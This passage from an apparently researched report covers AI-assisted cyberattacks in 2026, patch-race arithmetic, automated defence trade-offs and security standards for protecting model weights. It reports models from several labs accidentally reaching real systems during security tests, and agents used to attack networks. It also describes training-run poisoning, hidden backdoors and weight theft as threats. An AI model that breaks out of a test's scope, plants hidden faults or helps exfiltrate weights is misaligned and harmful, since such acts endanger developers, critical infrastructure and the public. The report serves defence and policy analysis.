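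The individuals in these cases were weakest at secrecy. Frkoo exposed the address of a server used in the attacks and the codes that controlled several of the operation's messaging accounts, and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network. ARTEX users were also careless about their own tools. One ready-made copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor, and in early November researchers found 62 internet-facing installations running it. According to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026), ARTEX also makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, although defenders struggle to react in time. Setting off alarms would ruin an operation meant to last a year, but it is acceptable to a thief who leaves the same day, and an extortionist has to reveal the attack anyway when contacting the victim.

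Finally, states protect their own hackers from arrest. South Korean police had arrested the alleged ringleader and sent his case to prosecutors within ten days of the last break-in they counted. An officer of a foreign intelligence service would have stayed at home, beyond the reach of the victims' police. Where hackers live can also protect them, as it does ransomware gangs in tolerant countries. The Changsha students lacked this protection because their victims were in China, where police could easily reach them. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) describes a case that may end differently from the ringleader's. An attacker, apparently Chinese-speaking and after money, used ARTEX against at least five South Korean lenders in about a week, and investigators could not tell whether they were looking for one person or an organised group.

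## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Individual cases show how AI changes an attack, but they can't show whether defenders as a whole are falling behind attackers. Defenders can buy the same models, and break-ins prevented by a patch don't appear in case reports. National cybersecurity agencies see more incidents than any single company does, and several of them warned of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

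### What national agencies counted

The UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, describes a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency relied on incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported and gave no count. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". AI agents were finding forgotten keys and unprotected APIs that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

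The rise in attacks came quickly. As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC attributes the rise to free offensive frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold API access. The timing fits this explanation, since ARTEX appeared in July and attackers were using it by August.

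Switzerland's published figures show how unstable early counts of attacks involving AI agents can be. On 24 November the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* announced the country's first reported cases and said the attackers had got in every time. Two days later the agency's director spoke of five confirmed attacks, four of them successful. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain the change. By 2 December the count had risen to ten institutions in four sectors, but the number of successful attacks had fallen to three, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026). Either the agency had reclassified at least one case, or it was counting institutions differently from attacks.

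The early figure of four in five is a poor measure of how often such attacks work. The small and medium-sized companies among the victims came forward voluntarily, and a company that kept an agent out may never have noticed it. The success rate was much lower in one campaign that outsiders can see in full. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign in which a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them, fewer than one in twenty.

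The American warnings are broader and less precise. The FBI's notice of 5 December, based on its own investigations and on reports it had received, named no victims and gave no total. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks, but it does not separate attempts from break-ins.

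The FBI lists several signs that an attacker is using an agent: very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords. ARTEX sometimes also leaves its own name in the traffic, which is good evidence but easy for an attacker to remove. The behaviour is harder to hide, but a well-written script could produce some of it. These signs can establish that an attacker used an agent in a particular case, but not that the attack would not have happened without one.

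Other figures are counts of tools. A survey of the public internet between June and late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. The Swiss agency found that the number of freely reachable AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October. Some of these belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so neither figure measures attacks. The agencies agree that AI-assisted attacks are rising, but none has shown by how much.

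### The race over patches

The number of previously unknown flaws (zero-days) that attackers exploited each year was fairly stable before 2026. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 in the previous four years. The autumn attacks mostly used known weaknesses, where the outcome depends on whether defenders install an available fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

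Attackers can study a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. If they finish writing an exploit E days after the patch is released, and a system's owner installs the patch P days after release, the system is exposed to that exploit for P − E days, or not at all if the owner installs the patch first.

Suppose an organisation installs a patch 30 days after its release. If attackers need 20 days from the release to write an exploit, the organisation is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts that to one day, the organisation is exposed for 29 days, even though its staff are no slower than before.

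| Owner installs the patch after | Days exposed if the exploit takes 20 days | Days exposed if the exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 15 days | 0 | 14 |
| 30 days | 10 | 29 |
| 90 days | 70 | 89 |

Faster exploits reduce security most for organisations that were reasonably careful about patching. An organisation that takes 15 days to patch used to be safe and no longer is, while one that takes 90 days was already in danger.

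The effect is larger for an organisation that updates its computers in batches. An organisation with 300 computers that updates ten a day needs 30 days to finish. If the exploit arrives on day 20, 100 computers are still vulnerable, and that number falls steadily to zero by day 30, for a total of about 500 computer-days of exposure. If it arrives on day 1, 290 computers are vulnerable and the total is about 4,200, more than eight times as much.

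For some flaws, one day is a realistic estimate of the time from disclosure to a working exploit. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before a fix existed. YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) reports that security researchers, including some at Huntress, used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Those researchers were defenders, but criminals can use similar models.

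At least one group has automated the whole step of turning patches into attacks, with Exploit_agent, the system described earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group found it running on an exposed server that also held stolen data and password-guessing scripts. A person still built the system and chose its targets. Google's researchers suggest that attackers with language models may now find it more efficient to exploit N-days than to hunt for zero-days, because software makers release new patches so regularly.

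That supply is growing, partly because defenders are using AI to find flaws. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* says the NCSC advised IT teams to patch within hours after AISI's Zero Energy results in December. In the example above, only an owner who patches within hours avoids exposure entirely.

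### What defenders gain

Software makers avoid the race if they find a flaw before release, because attackers then have no patch to study. They also have the source code, and one correction protects every future customer. Google has used its Big Sleep agent to look for flaws since before the current generation of models, and Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, called one of its results that summer a milestone. Newer models search much more deeply. The OpenAI model that needed 41 hours to attack a released browser could have done the same work for the browser's maker before release.

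AI can also help defenders find exploits that attackers already have. In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company's discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and that caution is appropriate because no one can know what would have happened without the discovery.

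The number of zero-days that attackers exploit in 2026 and 2027 will be a better test. If defenders are finding flaws faster than attackers, the count should eventually fall below the usual 60 to 100 a year, even though attackers have better tools. A higher count would be harder to interpret, because better detection also uncovers more attacks.

Fixing flaws is harder to automate than finding them. A model can draft a patch as readily as an exploit, but someone has to check that the patch closes the flaw and doesn't break anything else. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system in which agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Futurescot, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would contain intruders in real time. Cyber Shield is still a research programme, and the NCSC says it doesn't yet know how to make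 autonomous defensive actions safe enough.

Detection has also improved. Current frameworks are easy to notice, although the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. Italy's national incident response team found that each of an agent's actions can look like ordinary traffic. Context reveals the agent, such as where requests come from, how often they arrive and in what order. Software can compare millions of records of these requests far faster than a person can.

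An early warning is useful only if someone acts on it in time. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the operator told an AI agent to find a way in, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to", according to IT Pro.

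### Why defenders automate less

The FBI recommends automatic containment, which cuts off a suspicious machine or account without waiting for a person, but it also recommends that a person approve each payment (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The difference makes sense because staff can reconnect a laptop in minutes but may never recover money sent to a thief.

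Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that most defensive decisions are harder than this. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal because an exploit either works or doesn't, but a defender's agent often gets none. For example, a week without intrusions may mean that a new firewall rule stopped the attackers or that nobody tried to get in.

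Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an exploit fails, the attacker's agent tries another, but a failed patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon notes that some board members would see little difference between an attacker who stops the company's computers and an employee who does so by accident, except that they can reprimand the employee. A person therefore has to weigh each risky action and answer for it, which takes time that the attacker doesn't need.

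Even a very accurate automated defence can make disruptive mistakes when it monitors many computers. If software watches 10,000 computers, disconnects any it judges to be infected, and is wrong about one in a thousand healthy machines each day, it will disconnect about ten healthy machines a day. An office can tolerate that, but a hospital may not be able to if one of them runs a ward's monitors. Chismon suggests judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with safe jobs such as summarising threat reports for analysts.

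In November 2026, defensive work may have caused the harm it was meant to prevent. Outages disrupted Microsoft services and federal agencies including the Department of Agriculture and the NSA. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials blamed most of the outages on technical problems, though the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. Johnson writes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused part of the disruption.

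This evidence is too thin to show how often hurried patching breaks systems, but organisations do have to weigh that risk against the risk of attack while they test. Suppose one patch in a hundred causes an outage when installed without testing. An organisation that installs 100 patches a year should expect one such outage, or three if AI triples the number of patches. Testing each patch for two weeks would prevent most of these outages, but would leave the organisation exposed for 13 days whenever attackers have an exploit on day 1.

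### Whether defence wins in the long run

Several people who expect trouble now are optimistic about the long run. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, argues that developers will eventually build AI flaw-finding into the way they write software, and that code will then be harder to exploit than ever. Until then, he sees a "critical window of risk". deSouza runs Google's security products business, so he has a commercial interest, but his argument doesn't depend on Google's products. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush.

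The defenders' advantage depends on flaws running out. If a program has 100 flaws and its maker uses a model to find 80 of them before release, an attacker who uses the same model in the same way will find almost none of the other 20, because the model misses them. An attacker with a different but equally good method might find 80 percent of the remainder, or 16 flaws. The experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that the real result lies between these two cases, since testers with and without AI each found flaws that the other group missed. A better model will also find flaws that the last one missed, so makers have to repeat the search with each generation, preferably before attackers get the new model. This is why governments and developers want defenders to have early access.

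The optimistic argument also depends on owners installing the fixes. When AI finds 1,000 old flaws in a widely used program and the maker fixes them all, the new version is much safer. But attackers can learn about the flaws from the patches, and many customers will still be running the old version. Until those customers update, they are less safe than they were before the patches came out.

British officials expect attackers to gain more in the near term. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* says that AI has strong potential to improve defences in future but is currently making it easier and faster to find and exploit weaknesses. deSouza and Chismon don't really disagree about this period, but they emphasise different obstacles, which may not disappear at the same time. Better models will make software cleaner and patches more reliable, but a company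 will still need someone to take responsibility for an outage.

The evidence up to December 2026 favours attackers, though less dramatically than some of the warnings suggest. The NCSC believes that established security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests, and most of them got in through basic weaknesses such as exposed passwords. It is encouraging that defenders already know how to fix such weaknesses, but owners have known about them for years and haven't fixed them, which is the best reason to expect a long transition.

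### Who is on the losing side

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends mainly on how fast an organisation can change its systems. A large cloud provider writes much of its own software, employs people to test patches and can update thousands of servers in a day. But even well-resourced organisations can be breached. Attackers reportedly used ARTEX in an October incident that compromised the European Commission.

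**Hospitals** hold valuable records and rely on machines that staff can't easily switch off. Updating a scanner that is in use all day means cancelling appointments, and a bad update may harm patients as well as the budget. A hospital also can't let software disconnect equipment as freely as an office can. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists healthcare among ten sectors that ARTEX users had attacked. It doesn't rank them, so we can't tell from it whether hospitals suffer more than banks.

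**Small firms** often have no security staff, and the earlier cost calculation suggests that cheap automated attacks make them worth an attacker's time. But a small firm that keeps its email and accounts with a cloud provider gets many patches automatically and may benefit overall. A firm that runs its own server, with an old login page exposed to the internet, is in greater danger. Even a patch that arrives on time may sit uninstalled there for months.

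**Operators of old industrial equipment** have the most trouble patching. They may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install an update. If the maker has stopped supporting the machine, no update will come, so P in the exposure formula has no upper limit. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can exploit, and the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

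Published evidence of AI-driven physical damage is lacking so far. YAC News notes that investigators of recent sabotage of a Norwegian dam, Polish energy plants and refrigeration in French supermarkets described human operators who used exposed controls, weak passwords and custom malware. Getting into a water company's network is easier than working out how to stop the pumps, and two of the three attacks on Swiss infrastructure operators in the November count succeeded without causing major disruption.

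These operators can also defend themselves without patching, by exposing less to the internet. The NCSC's December advice told organisations to do this as well as to patch quickly. An attacker can't directly reach a flaw in a pump controller with no outside connection, however fast AI can write the exploit. Disconnecting the controller costs money and is inconvenient, because engineers who used to adjust it from home will have to drive to the plant.

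## Why AI computing is treated as a national security asset

An organisation that patches slowly mainly endangers itself and its customers, but a thief who breaks into one of the companies that build and host the most capable AI models may steal a tool for attacking everyone else.

The US government already treats AI data centres as a matter of national security. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared building them a national security imperative. The plan also called for standards for high-security AI data centres, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft that NIST published in response. The argument for government help in protecting these sites goes as follows:

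1. The most capable models give their users a real advantage in attack and defence.
2. A model's weights are a file, so a single theft passes on that advantage, and the thief can remove the safeguards.
3. An enemy could tamper with a model that armed forces or critical infrastructure rely on, or cut it off.
4. The companies that own the models and data centres bear only part of the loss from a breach, so they spend too little on preventing one.
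5. Only governments have some of the means of protection, such as intelligence about the attackers.

Two 2025 proposals make the case for treating AI computing as a national security asset. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, calls for a national effort over two to three years to make Security Level 5 (SL5) possible, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Nevo directs RAND's centre on AI, security and technology, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote the other proposal, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), with input from 21 security experts.

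### An advantage that lasts months

The test results described earlier are good evidence that the strongest models help attackers, and the US government has also seen this on its own systems. In a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", attributing the claim to the head of the NSA. But an unnamed official told Finley that finding flaws within hours does not mean the model could exploit them that quickly.

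Many security professionals doubt that any single model matters that much. More than 100 of them wrote to the US administration that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to the Associated Press. In AISI's tests, open-weight models trail the leading models by only about four to seven months, so a foreign intelligence service could wait for an open-weight model of similar ability instead of stealing a closed one.

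A few months' lead can still be valuable. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model with a lead of four to seven months can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The gap is wider for skills that open-weight models lack, such as the complete browser exploits that Kimi K3 never produced in ExploitBench. Defenders with early access can also use those months to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Because the lead is temporary, a model's weights need the strongest protection while it is ahead, and much less once anyone can download an equally capable model.

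### What a thief would get

RAND's 2024 study of model security calls weights an AI developer's "crown jewels" and warns that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so someone who stole the weights from a server running Fable for the public could gain the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved customers.

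However, the large size of model weights makes them easier to defend. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte of data or pass it on in conversation, as an employee could with a research idea. A thief who sent only one megabit per second to avoid notice would need about three months to move a terabyte, by which time much of a four-to-seven-month lead would be gone.

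A rival may not need to steal a model's weights, because copying the model's abilities through distillation may cost less than a break-in. Nevo lists distillation among the ways to attack AI systems, so he treats it as another route to guard against, not as a reason to leave the weights exposed.

Distillation also usually produces an imperfect copy, and the developer can see the requests and refuse them. Someone who distils Fable learns only from the answers that its safeguards let through, whereas someone who steals the weights also gets the capabilities that the safeguards block. An outsider cannot distil a model that the developer has not released. The objection is therefore weak for restricted and unreleased models, but strong for models on general sale with few safeguards, where distillation remains an easier route even if the weights are protected.

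### Models that other people depend on

Tampering and sabotage can harm everyone who relies on a model, whereas theft leaves the owner with a working one. If an enemy has compromised the AI that guards a network, the owner may be worse off than with no AI at all. Nevo argues that reliance on AI was already growing fast in 2025. He cites federal contracts related to AI, whose value rose almost 1,200 percent to $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023, and a survey in which the share of companies using AI to manage their cybersecurity rose from 17 to 55 percent in 15 months.

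An attacker could tamper with a model before anyone uses it. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the sabotage or poisoning of training runs among the main threats. Poisoning means adding training data that teaches the model a hidden fault. None of the campaigns described earlier involved a model that a foreign state had altered this way, though a well-hidden fault would not appear in such reports until someone used it.

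In the clearest example of a cut-off, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers. The Next Web (2026) reports that the NSA was allowed to keep using Mythos on classified networks, although parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5. The episode shows how quickly a customer can lose a model it does not control, even when no foreign enemy is involved.

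Customers can reduce this risk by being ready to switch models, as US Cyber Command is doing. A spare model works well in an outage if it is nearly as capable and runs in a different data centre. It does little against hidden tampering, because customers have no reason to switch while their main model seems to work.

### Why companies may spend too little

AI developers have every reason to protect products that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. Nevo and IAPS both argue that this isn't enough, because much of the harm from a breach falls on other people. Suppose a security programme costs C a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious theft by d. The theft would cost the developer L and everyone else E. The developer gains from the programme only if

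d·L > C

whereas society as a whole gains if

d·(L + E) > C

In an invented example, the programme costs $300 million a year and lowers the chance of theft by four percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. The developer would pay $300 million to avoid an expected loss of $80 million, so it declines, although the programme would save society an expected $800 million. The gap between the developer's loss and society's is even wider for tampering. Nevo points out that a backdoor planted for use in wartime does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so L, the developer's own loss, may be close to zero.

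Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not may fall behind them, even if all of them would prefer that everyone spent more.

Nevo's evidence that companies underinvest comes from their published commitments. In 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and Nevo notes that SL2 would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. He found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI for models with comparable dangers. These commitments are imperfect evidence because a company may do more than it promises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also describes current best practice among leading developers as falling short of SL5. That does not prove underinvestment either, because SL5 may cost more than it is worth for some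 models.

Strict security slows research as well as costing money. If it slows a developer's work by 10 percent, the developer loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If the developer has a six-month lead that a theft would erase, security protects more of the lead than it uses up when it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points, since 20 percent of six months is 1.2 months. The threshold is lower if the harm a thief could do with the model is also counted, but the delay is still a serious objection to strict security.

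Nevo proposes building the means of strict security now without necessarily using them yet, an approach he calls "optionality". Companies could keep working as they do today and switch to stricter protection when a model becomes important enough.

This answers much of the objection, but the option helps only if someone uses it before the theft. The competitive pressure that led a company to spend too little also gives it reasons to delay the switch. Some protections also have to be built into a data centre from the start. IAPS stresses that adding them later costs more and is sometimes impossible, and companies are building data centres now. A government that wants the option may therefore have to pay for it, or require it, before anyone is sure it will be needed.

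### The break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to attack the AI developer Anthropic. It did so under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for flaws in its defences. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

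Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident. Investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion, and at least three federal agencies are its customers (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. It also says Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which the 12-hour figure seems to leave out. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off access the same day.

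Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said every company struggles to control outside software, but Anthropic could have done better.

The incident is mixed evidence on underinvestment. Anthropic's own software apparently withstood days of attack, and nothing suggests that the weights were in danger. But Nevo's list of threats to AI developers includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. A foreign intelligence service could use salaries, job offers and private messages to work out which employees to approach. Weak business software can therefore help an attacker reach the weights, even if the two systems are not physically connected.

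### What a government can add

A company can study attacks on its own network, but it can't legally spy on the foreign agency behind them. Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to collect information on threats to AI systems and to speed up security clearances for people in the industry, so that agencies can share what they learn with them. He also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to run tests that commercial testers can't match, attacking important AI systems four times a year with zero-days, physical break-ins and the login details of simulated rogue employees.

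IAPS recommends that companies, in turn, tell governments about security incidents and near misses. It points out that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. An intelligence agency might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had more information to go on. IAPS's other recommendations are a security standard for AI data centres, public money for neglected research, and moving the supply of key components out of China.

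Governments can also vet staff more thoroughly than an employer can. The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 shows why stronger vetting appeals to security planners, and also its limits. Around 30 September, OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a conference room where executives discussed research, products and dealings with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) identifies it as a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99. OpenAI used its own models to help trace the device to the engineer, who had worked there since July 2025, then called in the FBI. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes a company statement that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

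The engineer, a Saudi national, has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations and is not charged with spying for a state. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family to argue that he might flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In late November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) quotes his lawyer as saying that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over.

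Government vetting might have revealed the engineer's foreign contacts before OpenAI hired him. But someone with such contacts isn't necessarily a spy, and excluding everyone who has them would deprive AI companies of many honest researchers. Nevo acknowledges that vetting has to be balanced against efficient hiring and may require changes to employment law. He cites the rules for American nuclear plants as a precedent. In this case, the company found the device through ordinary security work, and the government contributed its power to investigate and arrest.

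### Power and secrecy

Government help does not guarantee security. IAPS concedes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, and the Mythos test found flaws in some of them. This is a good reason not to make a government solely responsible for security, but a weaker reason not to add its intelligence and testing to what companies already do.

A more difficult objection is that protecting AI computing could give the government control over it. Nevo proposes that the government should eventually own full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and run them through partnerships like those at the US national laboratories. If the strongest models could run securely only in these data centres, the government would have great influence over who could use those models. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to learn how officials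 used that influence.

The June order to Anthropic shows that the danger is real. The security professionals who wrote to the administration argued that taking away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" was dangerous, and Anthropic also thought the government's concern did not justify the order. But the government did not need to own a data centre to issue the order, so keeping AI computing in private hands does not remove the risk.

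Most of the measures that Nevo and IAPS propose do not require public ownership. A government can warn companies about attackers, test their defences and publish a standard while leaving them in charge of their models. The objection is much weaker against these measures than against government-owned data centres, which would need an outside check on who gets access. Nevo's proposal does not describe one.

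### Which systems the argument covers

The argument about theft depends on a model being ahead of its rivals, so it is much weaker once an equally good model is free to download or easy to copy through its outputs. The argument about tampering and cut-offs is more durable because it requires only that important users depend on the model and that its owner does not bear their full loss. It applies even to an open-weight model that nobody needs to steal. In both arguments, governments have reason to step in because of the gap between the company's loss and everyone else's. Governments' special powers affect what they should do, but are not in themselves a reason to protect AI computing.

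| System | Danger from theft | Danger from tampering or cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Training run for a new leading model | High | High, because later users would inherit a hidden fault |
| Finished model that is well ahead of open-weight ones | High while the lead lasts | Depends on who uses it |
| Open-weight model used by an army or a power grid | None, since the weights are public | High |
| Older model used for ordinary office work | Low | Low, and mostly the customer's own loss |

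The strictest protection is currently practical for only some of these systems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for many other uses. Those limits would be especially awkward for researchers training a new model, who need to keep changing their software. Nevo's first pilot sites would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch.

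## Security levels and standards for AI data centres

A developer protecting a model has to decide which attackers to plan for, because stopping a lone amateur costs far less than stopping an intelligence service. Most discussions of this choice use the vocabulary of RAND (2024), a study of how to prevent the theft of model weights. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, which is the protection a system needs to stop attackers in that class.

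### RAND's five levels

The table gives one possible attack and one safeguard for each level. The real lists are much longer.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Example of an attack | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Exploiting a flaw that the owner has not patched | Regular software updates, with checks that they happen |
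| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | A physical security key as a further proof of identity |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access | Bribing an employee to copy the weights | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
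| SL4 | Most state operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Taking over servers with a stock of zero-days | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Working out secrets from how long a computer takes to answer | Making every answer take the same time |

To specify the security levels, the researchers listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting flaws and stealing passwords. The others cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other unusual routes to data, physical break-ins, tampering through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker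 full remote control of a computer costs $180.

Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. A safeguard generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. Eight methods were probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

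The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A site with excellent network security still does not meet SL3 if a bribed engineer can steal the model weights.

The experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

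### A standard for the highest level

Since 2025, a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force has worked on turning the highest security level, SL5, into written requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of them. The group works with security engineers from leading AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. It builds on Nevo's idea of optionality by adding a deadline: it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

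The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay (a set of additions) to the standard NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures, or "controls", that many high-security organisations already use. Many controls contain blanks for the user to fill in. For example, one requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, which the organisation chooses. The draft fills in this blank with operations on the protected weights or on the keys that encrypt them. It covers 43 controls in ten families.

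They start with whatever takes longest to arrange, which means buildings, hardware and staff:

- **Buildings.** The protected area has to meet construction standards that US intelligence agencies use for secret work, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices. Adding this to a finished data centre may be impractical.
- **Hardware.** Chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, and developing them takes years. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the server's main processor to keep their memory private, and their security design does not cover physical attacks.
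- **Staff.** The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest may enter the protected area without an escort, and always in pairs. A company needs time to vet enough of them.

The protected network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights sit in still more isolated enclaves, and hardware limits how much data can leave each one. A thief who got past every other defence would still have to extract a very large file within that limit. The limit also affects owners who train one model across several sites, since the draft would require them to move huge amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives.

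Isolation suits the draft's main intended use, a developer whose models do AI research inside the company, but not a model sold to the public, which has to receive requests from customers. A developer that also sells access to the same model needs another copy of the weights in a less protected place, and RAND lists less secure copies among the ways weights can be stolen. The draft can therefore protect a model most before its release.

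Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can do all of this alone. An employer can ask staff to complete a form like the government's security clearance questionnaire, but it can check the answers only against sources legally open to private companies. They suggest that adequate vetting may require classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation. Government help would also give developers access to stronger encryption devices and a programme for trusted chip manufacturing.

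### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

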